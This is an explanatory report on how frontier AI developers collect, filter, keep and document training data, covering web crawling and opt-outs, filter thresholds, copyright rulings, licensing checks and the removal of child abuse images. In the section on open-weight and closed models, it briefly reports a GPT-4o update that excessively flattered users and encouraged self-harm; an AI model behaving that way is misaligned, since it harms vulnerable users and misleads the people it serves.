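# Training data policies for frontier AI models: collecting, filtering, keeping and documenting the data

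## What a training data policy decides

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The developer trains the model on a huge collection of text, called the corpus. During training, a procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. Each item in the corpus, such as a web page, a book or a file of computer code, is called a document. The model processes each document as a series of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words.

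The training corpora of the largest models are far too big for anyone to read. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the top brackets on an official form, so the true figures could be much higher.

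A training data policy, or curation policy, is a developer's written set of rules for training data, which software then applies. It covers five decisions: what to collect, what to exclude, how good the remaining text must be, what to keep and for how long, and what to disclose.

### From web page to training run

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document how a web page, such as a university's article on soil chemistry, gets into the training data for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They released the data and code along with the models. Their largest model has 32 billion weights and is well behind the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google name similar steps in the public documents for their recent models but give no counts for them, so Olmo 3 is a worked example here, not evidence of what those companies do.

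A web page enters the pipeline when a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies it. Ettinger and colleagues took their web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using 104 releases up to the end of 2024. At this point a developer has to decide whose crawls to use, which licences to accept and whether to obey robots.txt, the file where a site's operator states what crawlers may fetch.

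The copy is raw HTML, full of menus, scripts and advertisements, and an extractor has to pull the article out of it. According to *FLUX* (2026), choosing an extractor means trading off how much text survives, how clean it is and how much computing the job takes. In Blu-WERP, one of the pipelines *FLUX* compares, harsh filtering at the next step largely cancelled the advantage of a good extractor. A policy that sets a separate standard for each step can miss this.

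Ettinger and colleagues next applied rule filters. They blocked the addresses of known spam and adult sites, then removed pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, repeated themselves or contained stock spam phrases. A language detector then discarded everything without English text. Of 252.6 billion documents, 38.8 billion remained. Other developers detect the language earlier. In *CORTEX* (2026), a fast, rough language check comes first, to save work on pages that will be discarded anyway. The language rule takes little compute but has a large effect, since it discards a page in Basque no matter how good the page is. Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Opus 5. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists Basque and Breton among the languages the company deliberately included.

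Most of what survives is repetition. Deduplication, the removal of copies, took Olmo 3's web pages from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion in three passes:

- Exact copies made up 67% of the documents.
- Near copies, such as the same article under a different header, made up 23% of what was left.
- Passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the collection accounted for 14% of the remaining text.

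Ettinger and colleagues kept only the most recently crawled version in each group of near copies. If another site had reposted the soil article, they might have kept the repost instead of the original, with the wrong address and perhaps different terms of use. A developer who wants to know later where a text came from has to record the addresses of the discarded copies too.

Classifiers then sorted the pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 quality bands. Developers use these scores to set their minimum standard. Safety filters remove illegal content, personal data and, at some developers, material that would help someone build weapons. These filters have no fixed place in the sequence. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, blocked adult sites at the start but searched their collection of academic PDFs for personal data only after deduplication.

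The last step before training is mixing. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different proportions of topics and sources, then used the results to predict the best mixture. Web pages made up 76.1% of the final 5.9 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%. The share of science and software rose, and the share of other topics fell. The developers also repeated the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. Roughly 3.15 billion web documents contributed at least one token to the mix, about one in eighty of those that entered the pipeline.

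Training software then joins the documents into one long stream and cuts it into pieces of equal length, 4,096 tokens each for the small model in *OPEN-1B* (2026). Once the model has trained on these pieces, the article has influenced the weights but isn't stored there as a separate item that someone could delete. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge has proved hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. This difficulty is the practical reason to decide on exclusions before training starts.

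### How a filter goes wrong

A filter is any rule or classifier that determines whether a document, or part of one, stays in the corpus. A blocklist gives a yes or no, but a classifier gives a score, so someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which removal begins. This choice can matter more than anything else in the pipeline. For *OPEN-1B*, the developers kept pages from one large web collection only if they had an educational score of at least 3, which removed about three quarters of them.

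Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of removed documents that deserved removal. Recall is the share of documents deserving removal that the filter removed. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, 100 of them contain private medical records, and a classifier scores each document from 0 to 1. The numbers below are invented.

| Threshold | Removed | Of these, medical records | Medical records missed | Precision | Recall |
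|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 80 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 90% | 45% |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter catches most of the records but also removes 80 harmless documents. At 0.9, it removes only five harmless documents, but more than half of the records reach the model. Getting both high precision and high recall would require a better classifier. Which error is worse depends on the harm, and the people who write the policy should make that judgement, not the engineer who runs the filter.

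At the scale of the web, even a low error rate affects millions of pages. If the same proportions held across the 9.7 billion pages that Olmo 3's developers had after deduplication, the 0.5 threshold would remove about 78 million harmless pages and still leave 19 million with medical records. Developers apply the same measures to filters that select what to keep. The language classifier in *CORTEX* has a recall of 0.984 for Chinese on a standard test, so it would wrongly exclude 16 in every 1,000 Chinese texts from a Chinese corpus. Casper and colleagues add that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from the beginning.

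### Midtraining and post-training

The soil article went into pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. The two later stages use different data and raise different policy questions.

Midtraining, also called annealing, comes between pretraining and the final tuning. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the developer shifting from general web text to a smaller, better selection rich in science, code and worked reasoning, while lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Part of the selection repeats the best pretraining data, but much of it is new. High-quality web pages and PDFs make up about a third of Olmo 3's 100 billion tokens of midtraining data, and Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of the total as synthetic, meaning a model wrote or rewrote it.

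Synthetic data, unlike crawled data, can carry licence restrictions from the model that generated it. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use a successful set of mathematics texts, but it carried such restrictions because it had been produced with Meta's Llama models, so they made their own version with Qwen3. A policy has to name the models that may generate training data and the terms attached to their output. It also has to settle how closely this data may resemble the tests later used to evaluate the model. For one dataset, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 new problems from each of 7,500 practice problems that belong to a well-known mathematics test, and they screened the final mix for the test's actual questions.

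Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists three kinds of data for it: instruction data (requests paired with good answers), reinforcement learning data (tasks on which the model's attempts are scored) and human-preference data (people's choices between competing answers). Paid workers produce some of this data. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it hires workers through outside platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack the model with hostile prompts.

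Conversations with users are another source, and they raise questions about consent, opt-outs and how long the developer may keep them. OpenAI states that it trained GPT-6 Astra on data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, but not on interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself. Anthropic used conversations with Claude where users had allowed it or had sent in feedback, and it may add data from employees' use of unreleased versions. Neither company says which stage of training uses the user data.

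The stages differ enormously in size, and developers do not draw the lines between them in the same place. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) has figures for two openly documented models, the smaller Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, counting long-document training as part of midtraining:

| Tokens | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
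| Olmo 3 7B | 5.9 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |

Midtraining accounts for about 2% of Olmo 3's training tokens and more than a quarter of SmolLM3's. A rule that applies to "pretraining data" would cover nearly all of Olmo 3's data but leave out trillions of SmolLM3's tokens. A careful policy defines its training stages or states that a rule applies to all of them.

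### Open-weight and closed models

How strict the policy should be also depends on how the developer intends to release the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers access only through a website or a programming interface.

The developer of a closed model can correct some mistakes after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot roll back downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Anyone who has a copy can switch off the safety filters around the model or train it further to undo its refusals. Decisions about training data are harder to undo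 because users cannot simply switch on knowledge the model never learned, though *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that they can still supply the missing information themselves.

### Where the decisions collide

Each of the five decisions is manageable alone, but a good answer to one can undermine the answer to another. Personal data is a simple example.

After deduplication, Ettinger and colleagues had 156 million academic PDFs, some with sensitive details about individuals. They removed a document if it contained such details and was of a type that people do not write for the public. Names and employers alone were not enough reason to remove a document, since every conference paper has them. The rule therefore keeps a conference paper but removes a bank statement with the same name and employer. They used two language models to sort the documents, one from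 the first page and the other from the first 5,000 characters, and removed about 7.6 million.

Suppose a developer applies this rule and also deletes the removed files from its storage. The account holders are safer, because nobody can leak or steal the deleted files. A year later, an auditor wants to know whether the filter caught bank statements or mostly threw out harmless papers. The auditor can't measure the filter's precision without a sample of the removed files. A log of scores would show how many files the filter removed, but not whether it was right to remove them. If the developer keeps the files instead, it holds millions of sensitive documents for an audit that may never happen. The policy has to specify, before the filter runs, whether the developer will delete the files, keep them, or use some arrangement in between.

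### Policy, practice and published statement

An auditor also has to distinguish the policy (the written rules), the practice (what the software and the staff did) and the published statement (what the developer tells the public about either). For example, a policy might require removing every document with a personal-data score above 0.8, but a job fails one night and 3% of the files skip the filter. If the company then publishes the statement "we filter personal information from our training data", the statement is true and the policy is sound, but the practice breached the policy.

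Frontier developers' published statements about their training data are mostly general. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Under the heading on illegal content, OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of digital fingerprints. Anthropic answers with a single sentence about "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Neither company gives a threshold, an error rate or a count of removals. Anthropic also writes that its crawler respects robots.txt "where appropriate", but does not explain in the form when that is. OpenAI states that its figures on types and quantities of data, dated 2 September 2026,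 also apply to all later releases of GPT-6 Astra, including any that it had not yet trained.

Outsiders can check the statement about Olmo 3's training data as well as read it. Ettinger and colleagues give the number of documents left after rule filtering as 38.8 billion in one paragraph and 38.7 billion in another. The difference is trivial, but anyone with enough computing power can run the released code on Common Crawl to find out which figure is right.

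## Choosing which sources may be collected

The first of the five decisions is what to collect. A developer can crawl the web itself, download a public collection, license an archive, buy and scan books, use its users' conversations, pay contractors, or have another model write the text. Each route depends on a separate permission. Permission also applies to a particular copy, so a developer can hold both a lawful and an unlawful copy of the same book, as Anthropic did.

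### The developer's own crawl

A developer that crawls the web has no contract with the sites it copies. In the United States, it relies on fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the work's market. In the European Union, the developer relies on Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data. This exception applies only if the developer has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out by expressly reserving the right.

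Before fetching a page, the crawler has to check for barriers such as a paywall and for an opt-out. Most opt-outs are in the site's robots.txt file. Every crawler gives a name with its requests, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler or ClaudeBot for Anthropic's. A compliant crawler downloads robots.txt first and looks for the group of rules under its own name. It follows the group for all crawlers, marked with an asterisk, only if it has no group of its own. If a newspaper closes its archive to all crawlers, then adds a group for GPTBot that closes only the login page, the file now allows GPTBot to take the whole archive, which the newspaper probably did not intend.

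Google-Extended works differently because no crawler has that name. Google's ordinary crawler fetches pages for search, and the Google-Extended rule controls whether Google may also train its Gemini models on them. Where a company offers no such rule, a site operator cannot allow search while refusing training if one crawler does both. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a new protocol for consent and payment, reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from mixed-use crawlers, and that a site that blocks them to avoid training can also disappear from search results. A robots.txt file also applies only to the site that hosts it. A photographer whose picture appears in an online magazine does not control the magazine's robots.txt or that of a site that reposts the picture.

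Website operators have nonetheless used robots.txt heavily. Between April 2023 and April 2024, *terms.txt* reports, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to more than 5% of the tokens in the web corpora studied, and to more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. A developer that honours opt-outs therefore loses a much larger share of the text from those sites than of the corpora as a whole. In the sample for *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 64.1% of robots.txt files had only rules that applied to all crawlers. Among sites with rules for particular crawlers, 19.9% named GPTBot, 14.7% ClaudeBot and 14.4% Google-Extended. An operator can name a crawler either to block it or to allow it, so these percentages do not measure blocking. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, found that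 GPTBot was both the AI crawler that sites most often blocked by name and the one they most often allowed.

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers tightened a robots.txt file in steps. They first allowed everything, then asked all bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then opened only a few pages, and finally closed almost everything to most bots. They compared each bot's behaviour under the stricter files with its behaviour under the original, because a bot that was already slow would otherwise seem to obey the delay. Overall, they found that bots complied selectively.

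The large developers' declared crawlers have a better record of following robots.txt files. An earlier study cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions* found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. Research summarised in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found only moderate compliance among AI bots, but attributed some breaches to spoofing, where one program uses another's name. Crawlers that hide their identity are a harder problem. In August 2025 Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler.

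A developer's own policy is most likely to fail when the official crawler checks robots.txt but a research team writes a quick scraper that doesn't. The policy should require all collection to go through one crawler, and every page should be stored with the crawler's name and the version of robots.txt it read. These rules will still be necessary with new formats. *ai.txt* (2025) proposes a file with much more detailed instructions for AI systems, but it too only states what the site operator wants and leaves enforcement to other tools.

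### Europe's rules on opt-outs

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. According to a recital, this applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained.

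The Act leaves the contents of the policy open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025, fills them in. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to:

- write the policy in a single document, keep it current and assign responsibility for it;
- bypass no paywall or other effective technical barrier when crawling, and skip sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers;
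- follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs;
- take technical measures against infringing output, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms;
- give rightsholders a contact point and handle their complaints.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Both companies still have the legal duty and must show compliance in other ways.

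Courts have not agreed on what form an opt-out must take. Mondaq's *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code* compares two rulings from 2024. A Hamburg court said that a clear notice in ordinary language could be enough, though it decided the case on a separate exception for research. An Amsterdam court held that an opt-out for material on the public web had to be machine-readable. A developer that reads only robots.txt is relying on the Amsterdam view. It is safer to have the crawler save each site's terms of use, a language model search them for opt-outs, and a lawyer check a sample of the model's decisions.

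The EU's Court of Justice may settle the point. Like Company, a Hungarian website operator, sued Google over Gemini's use of its articles, and Maciej Szpunar, one of the Advocates General who advise the court, gave his opinion in November 2026. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the company's articles, and warns that some of his views on them are provisional. According to *AI And Copyright* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hannes Snellman, he considers that the mining exception does in principle cover the training of language models, provided that the developer has lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out, though exceptional cases could still fail to qualify. The opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

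Each side found something to welcome. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports that a Google spokesperson called the exceptions vital to Europe's competitiveness and pointed to the controls that let publishers opt out. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) reads Szpunar's reasoning as support for opt-outs in natural language. The council also objects that publishers cannot enforce their rights without knowing what a developer used, and that a lack of evidence does not prove their work went unused. That objection applies to this case because Like Company's training claim faltered for lack of such evidence.

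Two rulings from the Munich Regional Court are much less favourable to developers. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, won against OpenAI in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court held that lyrics memorised by GPT-4 and GPT-4o counted as copies inside the models, and that the mining exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies. OpenAI has appealed, arguing that its models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone could simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026).

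In July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs, even though Suno had trained the model in the United States. Suno disputes the ruling and, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*, plans to appeal. *GEMA v. Suno* says that the mining exception did not apply because Suno had acquired whole works instead of extracting data about them. If higher courts agreed, very little training would be legally safe, since developers normally copy whole documents. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) stresses a narrower ground, that Suno had no lawful access because it had circumvented YouTube's download restrictions. Developers can address that ground immediately by prohibiting such circumvention. The question of memorised copies is harder to plan for, because the High Court in London, in a case against the image company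 Stability AI, took a different approach from the Munich court.

### Public collections

Common Crawl and similar collections save a developer the work of crawling, but they don't transfer any rights in the pages. The developer still needs fair use or the mining exception for its own copies. In the Hamburg case, the court accepted that LAION had created LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of image links and captions, for research. A company that uses such a collection to train a commercial product can't assume that the same defence covers its own use.

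The main risk of using an existing web archive is that sites may have opted out since it was collected. Most of the 104 Common Crawl releases behind Olmo 3 date from before April 2023, when hardly any site restricted AI crawlers. A newspaper that blocked them in 2024 is still in the older releases. Article 4 does not specify how a later opt-out affects copies already in someone else's archive, so the developer's policy has to. A developer can download the current robots.txt of every site in the collection and drop the sites that now block AI crawlers. This takes one small request per site but removes a good deal of well-maintained text. The Code of Practice does not clearly require it, since its crawling commitments concern crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf.

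The developer should also find out how the compiler obtained the files. Books3 was a freely available dataset of 196,640 books, and all of it came from pirated copies.

### Bought books, pirated books and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic acquired books. A co-founder downloaded Books3, a pirate collection, in early 2021 and at least five million books from a second, Library Genesis, that June. The company added at least two million from a third, Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022. It later became uneasy about training on these books but kept them. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He asked major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought millions of print books instead, many of them used. Contractors cut off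 the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued in 2024. Anthropic argued that all its copying served one purpose, training. Judge William Alsup disagreed and judged each use separately:

- Training language models on the books was fair use, because the purpose was so different from that of the books themselves.
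- Scanning the bought books was fair use for a narrower reason. One digital copy replaced one paper copy, and Anthropic didn't share it outside the company.
- Building a permanent library from pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought them, and it kept them even after deciding never to train on them.

The authors compared training a model on their books to training a person on them, and said they should be able to prevent such use. Alsup replied that readers may have to pay to obtain a book, but not each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also predicted a flood of competing books. Alsup accepted this but thought it was no more a copyright harm than teaching schoolchildren to write well. He found their argument that Anthropic could have trained on other books, or on none, stronger. But he reasoned that a model needs a vast amount of text,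 so using any one book was about as reasonable as using another.

The ruling does not cover infringing output. Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the authors' books, but the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given users infringing copies, and he said that such a claim would make a different case. His approval of scanning concerned print books that Anthropic owned and then destroyed, so it does not obviously extend to e-books, which usually come with licence terms that restrict copying. A policy for bought books therefore needs a purchase record for every scanned file and controls on what the finished model can reproduce.

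Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library, but Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The agreement, which also requires Anthropic to destroy pirated files, received final approval in July 2026. The Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) quotes the company's deputy general counsel, who emphasised Alsup's finding that training was fair use. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes authors' objections to the size of the payment, to the exclusion of books without a registered copyright, and to the default rule that publishers with a current contract take half. After fees and costs, about $3,127 remains for each of the 440,490 books claimed. Damages at trial could have ranged from $750 to $150,000 a book, or from $362 million to $72 billion for the 482,460 eligible books. By early September, two groups of lawyers had appealed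 over fees, and one author had filed a notice of appeal against the settlement.

### Contractors and text written by other models

When contractors produce the data, the developer's permission to use it comes from the contract. The contract should transfer the rights in the work and list the sources and tools that the workers may use. The usual failure is that a contractor builds the data from material it had no right to copy.

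This happened to ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a licence, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). ROSS then hired another company to write training data. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* reports that this company produced roughly 25,000 memos. The memos turned Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of points of law, into questions and paired these questions with passages from court opinions.

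On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that ROSS's use of Westlaw's headnotes was not fair use. ROSS had used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw, and it could have worked from the court opinions, which are free to copy. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* notes that ROSS was held responsible for its contractor's copying, and advises developers to demand provenance, licences, warranties and indemnities (promises to cover losses) from data vendors. Provenance matters more than an indemnity from a small vendor, which would cover little of a bill the size of Anthropic's.

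The ruling is the first by a federal appeals court on AI training, but it does not decide the chatbot cases. ROSS's tool found existing passages and could not write anything new, a difference the court pointed out. A case more relevant to chatbots is pending in New York, where publishers and others are suing OpenAI. The US Department of Justice has told the court there that training a language model is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose.

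*ROSS* is also relevant to synthetic data. If a contractor's rewriting does not make up for a missing permission, a developer should not expect a model's rewriting to do so. For each synthetic dataset, the policy has to require a check of both the terms of the model that wrote it and the rights in any text the model worked from. Olmo 3's developers dealt with the model terms by replacing data written with Llama. Many commercial providers forbid customers to train competing models on their output. Developers typically run into trouble when a dataset passes through several people or groups and nobody records which model wrote which part, so they can no longer tell whose terms apply.

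### User conversations

Permission to train on users' conversations comes from the terms of service, the user's settings and, where privacy law requires it, consent. The developer has to check the setting that applied when the conversation took place, and exclude conversations from customers whose contracts rule out training. How long it may keep the conversations is a separate decision.

Users who agree to training can give permission only for material they have the rights to, which usually excludes a colleague's report or a chapter of a novel that they paste in. The developer can remove long passages that match known published works, but it has no such list for private documents. A cautious developer would leave out uploaded files and use only what the user typed. Another common failure occurs when a user switches training off but an export made the previous week still contains the conversation.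 Developers can catch most of these cases by checking the settings again just before each training run.

### Licensed archives

A licence gives developers legal certainty while the law is unsettled, and often cleaner files than a crawler would collect. The main dispute between developers and rightsholders is whether developers should need one.

Under the fourth fair-use factor, courts disagree about whether lost licence fees count as harm. Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that copyright does not entitle authors to it. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also refused to count lost licence fees, because anyone who relies on fair use has by definition not paid, and treating the missing payment as harm would be circular. The Third Circuit did count a developing licence market against ROSS. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the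 law firm Baker Botts suggests a way to reconcile the rulings: lost fees may be irrelevant if the use is transformative, but may decide the fourth factor if it isn't.

Chhabria's ruling gives developers only limited reassurance. He found for Meta on the evidence the authors had presented, but warned that AI-written work flooding the market could defeat fair use in a better-prepared case. Alsup had dismissed this same harm, so the two judges who approved training on books disagree about what would make it unlawful.

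Developers also argue that licensing is impractical. Anthropic told Alsup that negotiating with so many rightsholders would cost more than the licences were worth, and Alsup thought the evidence could support either side. The argument is strongest for scattered works, such as blog posts and forum comments, whose owners are hard to find. It is weaker for books and news, because one contract with a publisher can cover millions of articles, and rightsholders claimed 91% of the books in the Anthropic settlement once there was a list of works and a payment on offer. The European publishers want voluntary, negotiated licences, and they argue that a service that answers readers' questions from the publishers' reporting removes the reason to visit their sites.

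Before signing a license, a developer should check whether the seller owns the rights it is selling. Newspapers often don't own them. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by putting their articles into electronic databases without permission. An old print contract may likewise not mention AI training.

### An acceptance checklist for one source

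Suppose the *Harbour Gazette*, an invented regional newspaper, offers a developer its archive of 2.4 million articles. The developer's data team fills in the checklist before anyone signs an agreement or copies any articles.

| Check | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does the seller own the text? | Staff wrote 1.9 million articles, news agencies 310,000, and freelancers with print-only contracts 190,000 | Take the staff articles, refuse the agency articles, and hold the freelance articles until the writers agree |
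| Does the licence cover training? | The draft permits "indexing and analysis" | Name every training stage, later models and synthetic rewriting |
| Does it cover a chatbot's answers? | The draft does not mention them | Prohibit live retrieval of articles unless the *Gazette* agrees to it separately |
| How will the files arrive? | The *Gazette* will send them, but its robots.txt blocks AI crawlers | Accept the delivery and keep the crawler off the site |
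| What happens when the licence ends? | The draft demands deletion of "all copies and derivatives" | Limit deletion to stored files, and state that trained models may remain in use |
| Does the text need other screening? | The archive includes decades of court reports | Send it for personal-data review before training |
| Are the ownership labels right? | Of 200 supposed staff articles, 6 came from agencies | Return the list for correction |

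The errors in the last row could end the deal. Six errors in 200 is 3%, which would mean 57,000 agency articles in the staff collection. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The *Gazette* searches the text for agency credits and sends a corrected list. The developer then draws a new random sample of 300. If it finds no agency articles, it can be about 95% confident that they make up less than 1% of the collection. As many as 19,000 could still remain, so the contract should require the *Gazette* to report any it finds later and the developer to remove them before the next training run.

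## Removing illegal content and personal data

A developer can have the right to collect a source but not to keep everything in it. A licensed photo archive may contain an image of child abuse, and a lawful crawl will pick up thousands of home addresses. Developers have the least discretion over sexual images of children, because merely possessing them is a crime in most countries.

### Finding sexual images of children

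Developers look for these images mainly by hash matching. A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Police forces and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. The developer computes the hash of every file it has collected and removes any file whose hash is on a list, so nobody at the company has to open the image.

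A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, identifies only exact copies of an image. If someone crops the image or saves it again at lower quality, the hash changes completely and the filter misses the copy. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, reflects how the image looks, so a resized copy has a similar hash. The developer has to decide how close a match must be, and a looser setting flags more innocent images.

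Hash lists can't detect an image that no analyst has seen. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on a new law, describes a police database of millions of files and acknowledges that a scan against it misses new material. For unknown images, developers use classifiers that estimate whether a picture is sexual and whether it shows a child. These can misclassify young-looking adults, medical photographs and family snapshots. Image generators have increased the amount of material that hash lists miss, because every generated file is new. The factsheet reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the growth rate it gives implies that the IWF identified 13 in 2024.

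US law requires online service providers to report apparent child abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about them, but does not require providers to search for them. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had searched data it gathered for AI training and found hundreds of thousands of suspected items. Amazon said it had deliberately set a loose threshold, which produced many false matches. The center complained that it could do little with the reports because they omitted the source of the material. Developers can avoid this problem by storing the source address with every file.

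### Why developers can't test the filter themselves

To measure a filter's recall, a developer normally needs a collection of examples that the filter should remove. Assembling such a collection of child abuse images is a crime. UK law treats downloading such an image as making one. US federal law prohibits knowing possession, with a narrow defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them.

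The same laws hinder tests of finished models. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies that test whether a model can produce abuse images are breaking the law or running a serious legal risk, so they cannot tell whether their safeguards work. Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation and make it a crime to breach them. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers.

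Section 111 covers tests of whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or can be used to create it. An authorised developer could therefore try to make its own image model produce abuse images. Keeping a collection of real abuse images to measure a training data filter does not appear to count as such a test, so the new law probably does not solve that problem.

Developers can partly test their filters without holding illegal images themselves. An organisation that lawfully holds such images can run the developer's filter on them and send back only the counts. The developer can also add the hashes of a hundred harmless pictures to its blocklist, scatter the pictures through the corpus, and check that the pipeline removes them all. The second test would reveal a skipped folder or a failed job, but not how well a classifier recognises abuse.

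### LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the public collection of image links at issue in the Hamburg copyright case, is the best-documented failure. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, says it contains more than 5.85 billion entries drawn from Common Crawl (LAION, 2023). LAION ran its own filters before releasing the dataset.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* announced that the LAION-5B dataset included hundreds of known child abuse images and that developers had used it to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, describes the full investigation. His team worked mainly by hash matching, without viewing the images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.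 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) reports that the team found more than 3,000 suspected images. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of these as abuse or likely abuse. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes that the team had examined only a subset of the files, so there were probably more.

People who had downloaded the linked pictures to train a model were the most exposed. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone with the full dataset had abuse images on their computers unless they had taken extraordinary precautions. 404 Media also found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that such images might get into their datasets.

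LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press a day before publication, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or months. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford team wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Runway removed that version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, but this did not affect copies already downloaded.

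LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had received 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian centre, and 3,114 more from Thiel. It compared these with hashes of its images and links, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it never had to open a link. It removed 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008.

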